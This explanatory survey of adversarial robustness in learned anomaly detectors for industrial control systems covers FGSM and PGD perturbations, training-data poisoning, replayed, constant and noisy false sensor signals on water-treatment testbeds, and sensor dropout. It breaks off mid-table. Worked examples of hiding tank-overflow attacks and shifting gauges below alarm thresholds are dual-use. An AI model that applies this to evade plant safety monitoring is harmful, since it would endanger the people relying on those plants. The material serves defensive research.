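# How learned anomaly detectors in industrial control systems hold up against adversarial inputs, missing sensors and new plants

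## How learned detectors watch a plant, and the three ways they are tested

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, actuators, controllers and supervisory computers that runs a physical process such as water treatment, oil refining or power generation. Over the past decade, researchers have trained machine-learning models on the records these systems keep, to warn operators when the readings look abnormal. Such a model, called a learned detector, gives each stretch of readings an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

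Learned detectors often do well on public test data, but researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some argue that the physics of a plant protects the detector, because the readings constrain one another and a false one is hard to hide. Others argue that the detectors are brittle, and that a small, well-chosen change to the input can make them fail. The evidence comes mostly from a handful of datasets and three kinds of test: altering the readings on purpose, removing some of them, and moving the detector to another plant.

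### From the sensor to the alarm

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, works out a command and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve or a pump, which acts on the process. The loop then repeats, and each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

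The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, one level above the PLCs, gathers readings from the whole plant, shows them to operators and can issue its own commands. A database called the historian logs the values over time.

The learned detector usually works at this upper level. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume a typical arrangement with a neural-network detector in the SCADA system and simpler rule checkers inside the PLCs. The rules encode invariants, which are relations that must hold in normal operation, such as inflow raising a tank's level. The learned detector's input is a set of channels, each of which is the stream of values from one sensor or actuator.

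The detector receives data about the water only through the plant's networks. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes two such networks in SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) built for research. One links sensors and actuators to the PLCs, and the other links the PLCs to the SCADA system. A failing sensor, a broken link or an intruder can each change the data before it reaches the detector, which has to assess whatever it receives.

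Plants do use fixed upper and lower limits on each channel, which are much simpler than a learned model but miss some suspicious behavior. *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of large volumes of water leaving a tank at night, when demand is low. The flow may be within its historical range and suspicious only because of the hour. A model that takes in many channels over time can in principle detect this.

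### Why training uses normal data alone

Most classifiers learn from examples of everything they have to tell apart, but almost no examples of attacks on industrial plants exist. *RNN-based Early Cyber-Attack Detection for the Tennessee Eastman Process* (Filonov, Kitashov and Lavrentyev, 2017) gives three reasons: cyberattacks on real plants are close to unique events, the industry does not want to share its data on them, and attacking real equipment to collect examples costs too much. Normal operation produces new data every second, so detectors are usually trained on normal data alone and treat any departure from it as suspicious. This also means that nobody needs to list the possible attacks in advance.

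A detector trained this way cannot tell a dangerous departure from a harmless one, so maintenance or a change of product can set it off. The training record also has to contain only normal operation, which is hard to achieve even in a laboratory. Goh and colleagues started their recording with empty tanks, and the plant needed five to six hours to settle. According to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page, the first half hour captured a tank draining, a maintenance step outside normal operation, and in 2018 the university issued a second version without it. Similarly, SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page reports that in 2019 the university removed readings from periods when its water-distribution testbed had been unstable. In a working plant, if a fault or intruder went undiscovered during the recording, the detector would learn its effects as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection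 Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT under this kind of contamination.

### How the detectors score

Forecasting detectors predict the next readings from the recent ones and score the gap between prediction and observation. Filonov and colleagues built one that predicts all the channels with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. The detector sums the squared errors and smooths them over time. Kravchik and Shabtai (2018), in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the same general idea to SWaT. They found that small convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along the time axis, did better than recurrent ones and trained faster. Their method caught the vast majority of 36 attacks with few false alarms, a good result at the time.

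Reconstruction detectors compress a window of readings into a short internal code and then rebuild the window from it. The best-known design is the autoencoder. It is trained only on normal windows, so it should rebuild an abnormal one badly, and the rebuilding error is used as the anomaly score. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that recent work increasingly relies on this approach. The paper also warns that a model with many parameters may generalise well enough to rebuild a slightly manipulated window too, which would keep the error small.

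Density models estimate how probable a window is under the distribution of normal windows and flag the improbable ones. Some use normalising flows, which are chains of reversible transformations that turn a simple distribution into one that approximates the complicated distribution of real data.

Graph models treat each channel as a node and learn which channels depend on which others. They differ from other detectors more in structure than in how they score anomalies. GDN, a well-known example, forecasts each channel using data from neighbouring channels and scores the forecasting error. GBAD scores reconstruction error, and GANF combines a learned graph with a normalising flow.

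Unlike the other detectors, supervised classifiers train on stretches of data labelled as normal or attack, and they output a label or a probability. They can be very good at recognising attacks that resemble the labelled ones, but each testbed has only a few dozen labelled attacks, which its own researchers designed. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) observe in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* that most anomaly detection works without labels.

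### From score to alarm

A detector raises an alarm when its anomaly score crosses a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. Filonov and colleagues set the lowest threshold they considered at the 0.999 quantile of the smoothed error on their training data, so one time step in a thousand exceeds it even when nothing is wrong. Their simulated plant produced 1,000 points an hour, which works out to about one such step an hour. The number of separate alarms would be lower, because smoothed errors tend to cross a threshold in clusters.

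Jia and colleagues instead set thresholds by comparing the detector's output with the labels of recorded attacks, which is impossible at a plant that has never recorded one.

The simplest rule compares each score with the threshold and then forgets it. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the term "stateless" for such detectors, and "stateful" for those that keep track of past errors. The most popular stateful rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the notation of Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, it reads:

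S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + z_k − b)

Here z_k measures how far the readings at step k lie from the prediction, and b is a fixed bias that the rule subtracts at every step. When the sum S passes a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero.

The running sum can catch a small, lasting deviation that a single-reading threshold misses. Suppose z is normally about 1, b is 1.5, and both the single-reading threshold and τ are 4. In normal operation each step would lower the sum by 0.5, but the sum can't go below zero, so it stays there. If a sensor drifts and z rises to 2, the stateless rule raises no alarm during the drift, because 2 is below 4. The CUSUM grows by 0.5 at every step and passes 4 on the ninth.

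Murguia and Ruths scale the error by its normal variability, so z averages exactly m, the number of sensors, when nothing is wrong. If the bias b is smaller than m, the sum grows even without a fault or attack and eventually triggers a false alarm, however high τ is. Once b is fixed, engineers can choose τ to give an acceptable false-alarm rate. The extra tuning seems worthwhile, since *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* reports that Urbina and colleagues, working on industrial testbeds, found stateful detectors such as CUSUM preferable to stateless ones.

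### The public datasets

Real plants share little data, so nearly all researchers use data from testbeds, which are small working or simulated plants built for research. Four dataset names come up often, and one of them refers to two quite different datasets.

| Dataset | What it is | Channels | Normal data | Data with attacks or faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Working water-treatment testbed, six stages | 51 | 7 days | 4 days, 36 or 41 attacks |
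| WADI | Working water-distribution testbed | 123 | 14 days | 2 days, 15 attacks |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network of a mid-sized town | 43 | 1 year | Two sets, 7 attacks each |
| Tennessee Eastman, attack version | Simulated chemical process | 53 | 537 runs | 142 runs with attacks |
| Tennessee Eastman, fault version | Simulated chemical process | 52 | First 30 hours of each run | Next 70 hours, 28 fault types |

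Most papers use SWaT. The plant produces about five gallons of filtered water a minute, and its historian logged every channel once a second, for a total of 946,722 samples. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while SUTD's page lists 41, and papers use both numbers. Of the 36, 26 touched a single point in a single stage, so most of the attacks are fairly simple. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists new SWaT releases from February and March 2026, but comparisons published this year still use the recording from December 2015.

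WADI is connected to SWaT and has more than twice as many channels. Its attacks last about eleven minutes on average and make up less than 6% of the record that contains them.

BATADAL began as a 2017 competition among seven teams. Taormina and colleagues simulated a water network of 429 pipes, seven tanks and eleven pumps controlled by nine PLCs, and gave the teams hourly readings, which are much less frequent than SWaT's. The attacks interfered with actuators or falsified readings, and some false readings also hid the physical effect from the SCADA system. The first of the three datasets contains no attacks. In the second, the organisers labelled one attack fully and the others partly or not at all, which put the teams roughly in the position of an operator investigating after an incident. The organisers used the third to rank the teams.

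The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer model of a chemical plant that process engineers have used since 1993. Filonov and colleagues simulated cyberattacks on it that freeze a value, change it or add noise to it, and recorded 41 sensors and 12 controls. Other researchers use a version with equipment and process faults but no attacks, sampled every three minutes. Results on Tennessee Eastman are therefore comparable only when both papers used the same version.

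### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. With TP for true alarms, FP for false alarms and FN for missed anomalies:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a detector needs both to be high to score well. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes the three as the field's standard metrics, and its results show why one alone is not enough. On WADI, its detector reached a precision of 89.68% and an F1 of 58.25%, which implies a recall of about 43%. About nine in ten alarms were correct, but the detector missed more than half of the anomalous samples.

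None of the three measures how quickly a detector notices an attack, which is important when a tank is about to overflow. The BATADAL organisers based half of each team's score on this. Papers also differ in whether they count detections by the second or by the attack, which can change the scores a lot.

Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, ran 14 detectors under one protocol. They trained the detectors only on normal data and fixed the thresholds before testing. The table gives the F1 of seven of the detectors on unaltered data.

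| Detector | What it scores | SWaT | WADI | Tennessee Eastman (faults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPREC, a two-layer linear autoencoder | Reconstruction | 0.775 | 0.418 | 0.890 |
| USAD | Reconstruction | 0.763 | 0.339 | 0.834 |
| TimesNet | Reconstruction, using periodic patterns | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.850 |
| THOC | Density | 0.720 | 0.560 | 0.900 |
| GANF | Density, over a learned graph | 0.800 | 0.470 | 0.870 |
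| GBAD | Reconstruction, over a learned graph | 0.804 | 0.425 | 0.892 |
| GDN | Forecasting, over a learned graph | 0.815 | 0.539 | 0.825 |

On SWaT the families hardly differ. The simplest model in the study has an F1 within 0.04 of the best, and Zhevnenko and colleagues do not regard gaps of 0.01 to 0.02 as statistically significant. On WADI the families' scores vary widely, and their ranking changes completely. The high scores on the chemical process are somewhat suspect, because F1 depends on how common anomalies are. Faults fill 70% of each of those runs, so a useless detector that raised an alarm at every moment would have an F1 of about 0.82. On SWaT's attack days, where anomalies make up about 12% of the record, the same detector would get about 0.22.

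### A deliberate opponent

All of those scores come from data that nobody had tailored to the detector. The first of the three tests adds adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input chosen to make the model err. A budget, written ε, usually limits how far each value may move.

The standard methods come from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

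x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the input, y is the correct output, θ is the model's parameters, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to minimize. The gradient ∇ₓL describes how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign for each value and moves that value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. It takes a single step and very little computation.

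An abstract example with two inputs, a and b, shows the mechanism. The anomaly score is 2a − b, and the alarm threshold is 1.0. The normal input (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8 and raises no alarm. Let ε be 0.1, and let the score replace the loss, so that a successful perturbation causes a false alarm. The gradient is (2, −1). Its signs are plus and minus, so a should increase and b should decrease. If each input has to move by exactly 0.1, there are four possible perturbations.

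| Change to a | Change to b | New input | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.1 | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.1 | Yes |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | No |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.7 | No |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | No |

Only the sign pattern from the gradient moves the score across the threshold. The four scores average 0.8, the same as the original input's score, so choosing the signs at random would not change the score on average.

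The more inputs a model has, the further a chosen change moves its output compared with a random one of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the chosen change shifts the output by ε·m·n. With 51 inputs, as many as SWaT has channels, weights of size one and an ε of 0.1, the chosen change moves the score by 5.1, while random signs typically move it by about 0.7. Real detectors are not linear, so this is only an intuition for them, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for a single gradient step to work.

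Their evidence came from image classifiers to which they had full access. FGSM, limited to changing each pixel by a quarter of its range, made one handwritten-digit network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. They also trained two networks on images with random noise of the same size, but these still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM images. An industrial plant's detector that copes with random noise may likewise fail against a change chosen by an attacker, so a noise test cannot replace an adversarial one.

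Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each round takes a step of size α, and the projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point within the budget around the original input. In the example above, PGD would end at the same place as FGSM because the gradient of 2a − b is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, and recomputing it at every step usually finds a more effective adversarial input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no method that uses only gradients would do much better, which is why PGD became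 the usual test.

That conjecture is based on evidence from images, and plant data are different. A pump is either on or off, so its state can't change by a small amount, and a CUSUM alarm depends on a long run of readings instead of one input. In an image, the budget ε represents a change too small for the eye to notice, but for a plant somebody has to argue what it represents, such as sensor noise or a tolerance in the rule checkers.

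Tariq and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack in these tests. Evasion makes the detector miss a real anomaly while it is in use. Alarm flooding makes it raise so many false alarms that operators stop trusting it. The tests also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it directly requires full knowledge of the detector's internals, so a test that does this is white-box. In a black-box test, the attacker lacks that knowledge.

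### A fault

Sensors can also fail without an attack. Sensor dropout is the loss of one or more channels while the detector is running, or the simulation of that loss in a test. Zhevnenko and colleagues simulate it by setting a random 10% of the channels to zero, about five on SWaT. They don't allow recalibration afterwards because, they argue, nobody would have the chance to retune a detector at the moment a sensor fails.

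Mądry and colleagues define adversarial robustness by the largest loss over all the changes that the budget allows. A dropout test instead draws failures at random and averages the results, because faults aren't chosen to defeat the detector. As the example with two inputs showed, a detector can do well on average and still do very badly in the worst case, so a good dropout result is no evidence of how it would perform against an attacker.

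Most models cannot accept gaps, so missing readings must be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement also matters. Zero is a simple choice, but it can be a plausible reading. For a flow meter it may mean a closed valve, and in data rescaled around the average it means an average value. A more careful method is imputation, which replaces missing readings with estimates, often based on the channels that still work.

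### A change of place

Plant transfer means using a detector trained at one plant or machine on another. Vendors would like to train a detector once and install it many times, and a new plant has no long record of normal operation to learn from. Even with no attack or fault, every channel at the new plant may have a different range, timing and relation to the rest. The number of channels often differs too, and a model built for SWaT's 51 cannot take in WADI's 123 without some way of mapping one plant onto the other.

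A milder version of the difficulty arises when a single plant changes operating modes. Filonov and colleagues compared their network with an older statistical method on the simulated chemical process, which has seven normal modes. The older method needed a separate model for each mode and gave many false alarms whenever the plant moved between modes, while one network could cover them all. But the network had been trained on all seven modes and the transitions between them, and a detector moved to a new plant would not have had that training.

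In this literature, "transfer" can mean moving a detector to a new plant (plant transfer) or an adversarial input made for one model also fooling another (example transfer). Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different models, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial input. This matters for black-box tests because an opponent who cannot see the real detector may still be able to work on a substitute. Defenders want plant transfer but not example transfer, and results about one are not evidence about the other.

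## The view that plant physics makes detectors hard to fool

The case for trusting learned detectors starts from a difference between plants and images. A pixel can change without contradicting its neighbours, but the sensors in a plant all measure parts of one process. A water tank is a simple example. If its floor area is A, its level is h, and water flows in at a rate q_in and out at a rate q_out, then

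A · dh/dt = q_in − q_out

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, takes in 3 cubic metres an hour and releases 2. Its level should rise by half a metre an hour. An attacker who wants it to overflow might falsify the level reading so that it looks steady and the controller keeps filling. After an hour, the reported level is half a metre lower than the flow readings imply, and a detector that has learned this relation should raise an alarm. The attacker could avoid the alarm by letting the reported level rise at the right rate, but then the controller would close the valve when the reading reached full. If the attacker also falsified the inflow reading, it would disagree with the next instrument upstream. On this view, an attacker cannot make the tank overflow without triggering the alarm.

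The argument holds only if the controller and the detector receive the same readings and at least one related reading is genuine. The detector must also have learned how the channels move together, not just which values each one usually takes. Critics mostly dispute one of these conditions.

### An evasion test on SWaT

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, made this argument and tested it with a forecasting convolutional network and an autoencoder. For comparison, they also ran principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many channels by a smaller number of weighted sums. On SWaT, PCA detected attacks about as well as the networks did, with an F1 of 0.879 against 0.871 for the convolutional network and 0.844 for the autoencoder. They think this is probably because many of the relations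 among SWaT's channels are linear. They report no evasion results for PCA, so their claim about robustness covers only the networks.

In this white-box test, the attacker could falsify readings from several sensors and prepare the false values in advance. The attacker did not control the plant's network, so the controller and the detector always received the same values. Those values had to stay in or near each channel's valid range.

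False readings are harder to hide because the detector checks them over time. Its windows overlap, so each reading appears in several of them, and a false value has to fit the readings before it. To hide one false reading, an attacker therefore has to change earlier ones too, and these also have to look plausible.

Kravchik and Shabtai selected 18 SWaT attacks that had falsified sensor readings. They used gradients to search for an altered version of each attack that would stay below the alarm threshold and still have its physical effect. At first they set no limit on the size of the changes. Against a convolutional network that modelled a single channel, they found a false high water level that raised no alarm and would have made the plant drain a tank. When they added a second channel to the model, they still found readings that raised no alarm, but the false level was no longer high enough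 to make the plant drain the tank. Autoencoders gave the same result.

For some of the other attacks, the search failed even against a one-channel model. When Kravchik and Shabtai limited each change to a twentieth of the channel's normalised range, the search failed in every experiment. Defenders should model related channels together, since even one extra channel made a large difference here.

The evidence for such a broad claim is thin, however, because it comes from two kinds of network, one plant and 18 recorded attacks. The paper illustrates the outcome with two of those attacks and gives no success rate for the full set. Kravchik and Shabtai also had no access to the testbed, so the altered readings never reached a real controller. They judged the loss of physical effect from the shape of the false signal. They acknowledge that an opponent might be able to hide attacks that the dataset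 doesn't contain. A failed search is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better search might have succeeded.

### Corrupting the training data instead

An attacker who can't evade a trained detector might try to change what it learns, which researchers call poisoning. Because plants drift over time, operators may retrain a detector on recent readings. An attacker who controls a sensor could then shift its readings gradually until the detector classifies the planned attack as normal.

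*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found it very hard to poison a detector through its retraining data. The attacker knew the detector's internals and retraining schedule and could falsify sensor readings. The false readings had to go undetected without making the retrained detector raise false alarms on normal data. The study tested an autoencoder on ten SWaT attacks.

Most of the attacks were too large for poisoning to work, so Kravchik and Shabtai shrank them. Models of two channels then missed four of the ten. Adding two related channels to the model stopped the poisoning for three of those four. The detector had missed the fourth before poisoning because the shrunken attack was too mild, and halving the alarm threshold fixed this. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore called the autoencoder resilient to all ten. They attributed this resilience to the structure that physics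 gives the data and to the network's small size, which left few parameters that poisoning could shift without spoiling predictions on normal data.

A year later, two of the same researchers reported the opposite in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They tested seven of the ten attacks, again with full knowledge of the detector but with control of only one sensor. The simpler of their two methods poisoned the autoencoder for six of the seven attacks at every window length they tried, and for the seventh only at the shortest length.

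The number of channels can't explain the reversal, because for two of the attacks the team modelled the same four channels that had been hard to attack in 2020. But the attacks had changed. The 2020 test started from the recorded attacks, in which some false readings reached 1.8 on a scale where normal operation ended at 1. In 2021 the team imitated the attacks by altering normal recordings, and changed no reading by more than the channel's full normal range. They also rescaled the data and trained the model differently. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell which mattered most, but the earlier result clearly depended on details of the set-up.

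Poisoning still took a lot of work, because Kravchik and colleagues often needed more false data than there was training data, which gives operators time to notice. Lower thresholds and longer windows made poisoning even harder and reduced detection only slightly.

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested poisoning on a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. The plant's controllers reacted to the false readings, and these reactions disturbed other channels and set off the detector unless the attacker could predict them. Poisoning could also shut the plant down too early. The physics of a live plant therefore seems to make poisoning harder, though it doesn't rule it out. In a separate test on synthetic signals, false data made for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional detector in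 all 70 combinations of settings, although it lowered that detector's error.

Training data can also be corrupted without such careful optimisation. In August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* reported tests on SWaT in which recorded attack samples were mixed into the supposedly normal training data, or noise corrupted some of the normal samples. The assumed attacker knows the channels and the general method but can tamper only with the training data, altering or adding samples equal to at most 10% of it.

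How well the eleven detectors performed with clean training data did not predict how well they performed with contaminated data. The added attack samples most affected detectors that judge a reading by its distance from training examples, or by how densely those examples lie around it. The neural networks were less affected, and PCA and three other non-neural methods stayed fairly stable. Noise had little effect on any of the detectors.

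The ranking may partly reflect how the team split the data. For ten of the eleven detectors, they did not keep the recording in time order, so an added attack sample could come from the same attack as a test sample, perhaps a second apart. That would especially hurt distance-based detectors. Still, the result is a good reason to check training records carefully and not to choose a detector by its clean F1 alone.

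### Detectors that accepted impossible signals

None of this settles whether a well-trained detector has learned any physics. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested this more directly in *No Need to Know Physics* by giving detectors readings that no working plant would produce.

In Erba and Tippenhauer's black-box test, the opponent knew less than Kravchik and Shabtai's. It did not know the physics of the process and could learn only by listening to normal traffic. But it was better placed, because it could replace readings on their way from the controllers to the detector while harming the plant by some other route. Erba and Tippenhauer set no limit on the size of the changes. In the main tests the opponent controlled every channel the detector used, and in others only some of them.

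They tried three kinds of false signal. One was a constant value, which is impossible for the level of a tank that is filling. Another was random noise, which makes a level jump from one moment to the next. The third was a replay of old normal readings, which obey physics but describe the plant at a different time.

The four detectors were published at leading security conferences between 2016 and 2019, and none is a neural network. PASAD, by Aoudi and colleagues, compares one channel's recent behavior with its normal behavior. Feng and colleagues' detector automatically extracts invariants from all the channels. Urbina and colleagues' detector forecasts a single channel and applies a CUSUM to the errors. Chen and colleagues' detector is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal data. Its input is three channels of a simulated SWaT, each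 read at two moments. The table gives each detector's recall, first on the attacks as recorded and then with each kind of false signal hiding them.

| Detector | Data | As recorded | Replay | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | SWaT, one channel | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mined invariants | BATADAL, all channels | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Forecast with CUSUM | BATADAL, one channel | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
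| SVM | Simulated SWaT, three channels | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the four detectors accepted signals that violated the plant's physics. The invariants and the CUSUM caught the noise at first, but adjusted versions got past both. Only the SVM caught every constant and noisy signal, though it missed a full replay.

The invariants failed because many of them apply only after an event, such as a valve opening. Constant readings showed no event, so the detector had nothing to check. Falsifying four of the 43 channels was enough to reduce recall to about 0.01, compared with about 0.36 for three. A defender using such rules should therefore also treat readings that suddenly stop changing as suspicious.

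The experiments have weaknesses. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and they could not reproduce one detector's original results on SWaT and WADI. They also had to infer PASAD's threshold from a graph. Two of the detectors caught fewer than half of the anomalous samples even when no one had tried to hide them. But a fall to almost zero is too large for these problems to explain.

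A more serious objection is that PASAD and the CUSUM detector each monitored a single channel, so they could not have detected a contradiction between channels. Their failure is therefore weak evidence against the claim that related channels protect one another. The invariant detector is the better counterexample because it monitored all the channels.

The two sides also disagree about how capable an attacker to assume. Erba and Tippenhauer remark that Kravchik and Shabtai weakened the attacker from an earlier study in order to show robustness. Kravchik and Shabtai had defended the weaker attacker as more realistic, since sensors spread over a large area are easier to reach than a guarded control centre. Yet their paper also cites Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as a case in which attackers combined harmful commands with a replay of valid readings to the SCADA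 system. An attacker who can do this sends different readings to the controller and the detector, and so can hide the attack while carrying it out. The physical argument is therefore much stronger against an attacker who has reached only the sensors.

### Physics or regularities in the data

In records of normal operation, the statistical regularities of the data always agree with the laws of the process, so a detector can fit the records well by learning either. Most public attacks do not show which one it learned. Kravchik and Shabtai noted that most of the SWaT attacks they studied push a reading far beyond its highest value in training, and a detector that checked only the usual range of each channel would catch those. A high F1 on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned physics.

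Constant and noisy signals can distinguish detectors that have learned the plant's physics from those that have learned only regularities in its data, because these signals keep some of the regularities but break the physical relations. Erba and Tippenhauer concluded that PASAD had learned the distribution of the data rather than the dynamics of the process. Before testing, they had also predicted from each detector's design which false signals it would catch, and they overestimated the three weaker detectors. For example, PASAD and the CUSUM detector both follow a channel over time, yet both accepted signals whose behavior over time the plant could not have produced.

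The SVM did better because its input covered several channels at more than one moment. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without the second moment, a constant signal cut its recall from 1.00 to zero. When they kept both moments but gave it only one channel, all three kinds of false signal cut its recall to zero. A version they trained only on normal data resisted as well as the original, so the resistance did not come from the attack examples in the original's training data. This fits the evasion test on SWaT, where the result also depended on a second channel. But the SVM had only three channels to learn, all from a simulator, and a real plant has many more relations that a detector could miss.

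Modeling the physics better would not help a detector catch a full replay, because the replayed readings come from a real plant and obey every physical law. They are just out of date. A detector might notice a jump where the replay begins or ends, but the SVM compared readings 100 time steps apart and missed it. Otherwise, the detector needs a reading that the attacker does not control, which is why replaying only some of the channels can raise alarms.

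Erba and Tippenhauer point out that a human operator would easily spot their false signals. They recommend adding such signals to the public datasets, so that a detector cannot score well without being tested on them.

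## The view that small, chosen changes defeat detectors: tests with full access

A neural-network detector is a differentiable function that turns sensor readings into an anomaly score, and any physics it has learned is part of that function. Anyone who knows its parameters can therefore calculate which small changes to the readings would raise or lower the score fastest. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, while those of a chosen change add up, so a detector may work well through years of ordinary sensor noise and still fail on readings very close to the ones it handles correctly.

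Defenders of the physical argument would reply that a false reading contradicts the genuine ones. It does, but a detector has to tolerate some contradiction, because sensors are noisy and no model is exact. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied detectors in which this tolerance is explicit. For each sensor s, a model f_s predicts the reading y_s from the readings of the other sensors, y_−s. The detector raises an alarm when

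|f_s(y_−s) − y_s| > τ_s

Suppose three gauges measure the level of one tank, the detector predicts each from the average of the other two, and the alarm threshold τ is 3 cm for all of them. An attacker who controls one gauge can shift it by up to 3 cm without raising an alarm. If the attacker controls two gauges and shifts both by the same amount, the limit is still 3 cm, because a larger shift pushes the error on the genuine gauge above τ. But shifting one by 4 cm and the other by 2 cm gives errors of 3, 0 and 3 cm, which raise no alarm. The relations between the gauges restrict the attacker, but a systematic search finds larger undetected shifts than a guess would.

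Ghafouri and colleagues studied an attacker who knew everything about the system and the detectors but could alter only a limited number of sensors. The attacker's aim was to push a critical reading as far as possible from its true value without raising an alarm. The researchers proved that finding the best such attack is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They solved the problem exactly for linear regression, ran approximate searches against a neural network and an average of the two models, and judged the resulting attacks extremely effective. A lower detection threshold limits how far an attacker can shift the reading unnoticed, so the choice of threshold affects security as well as the number of false alarms.

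PCA and similar methods can also be evaded, because they accept whatever fits their summary of normal data. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) notes that false data aligned with that summary can get past them. Kravchik and Shabtai found that PCA detected SWaT's recorded attacks as well as neural networks did, but they reported no evasion results for PCA, so their finding doesn't show whether it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

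### What full access can prove

In the tests described here, the attacker knows the detector's internals. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD on models of energy use in this white-box setting because full access makes attacks more effective. A successful search proves that a harmful input exists within the stated limits, which refutes any claim that the detector is safe within them. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to obtain that access or to deliver the altered readings at the right moment. If a search hides 90% of the recorded attacks, that figure measures the detector's worst case, and the chance of a successful attack on a real plant could be far lower.

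### Why methods for images need changing

FGSM changes an image to increase the classifier's loss and make its label wrong. An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label, as *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) describes for classifiers of vibration signals. Most plant detectors output an error score instead of a label. Their loss is usually the prediction or reconstruction error itself, so standard FGSM raises the score and triggers alarms, which makes it a test of alarm flooding. To evade detection, an attacker has to lower the score and keep it low for as long as the real attack lasts, whereas an image classifier has to be fooled only once.

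Forecasting detectors pose a further difficulty for an attacker, because each reading is first compared with a forecast and then used to make later forecasts. If a very simple detector expects each reading to equal the previous one, the readings 5, 5 and 9 give errors of 0 and 4. Changing the middle reading to 7 reduces the second error from 4 to 2 but raises the first from 0 to 2.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues found that on SWaT, a gradient step meant to reduce the anomaly score often increased it, because the step also changed the values that the forecasts had to match. They concluded that fooling such a detector takes larger changes and stronger search methods than fooling an image classifier.

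The usual limit on the size of each change doesn't suit on/off channels, so Jia and colleagues limited changes in sensor readings by percentage but had to switch actuators from one state to another. For a pump, that is the largest possible change, and a simple rule may detect it.

### Hiding real attacks

Zizzo and colleagues tested evasion alone. Their detector was a recurrent network that forecast SWaT's readings and summed the errors over ten time steps. The attacker knew the detector and had an accurate model of the plant, but could not predict the random noise in the sensors. The attacker could replace the data that some channels sent to the detector without affecting the controllers, so the original attack on the plant continued unchanged. The test limited how many channels the attacker could falsify but set no limit on the size of each change, although the detector still monitored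 the falsified channels.

| Channels monitored | Attacks detected at first | Of these, hidden | Average number of channels falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
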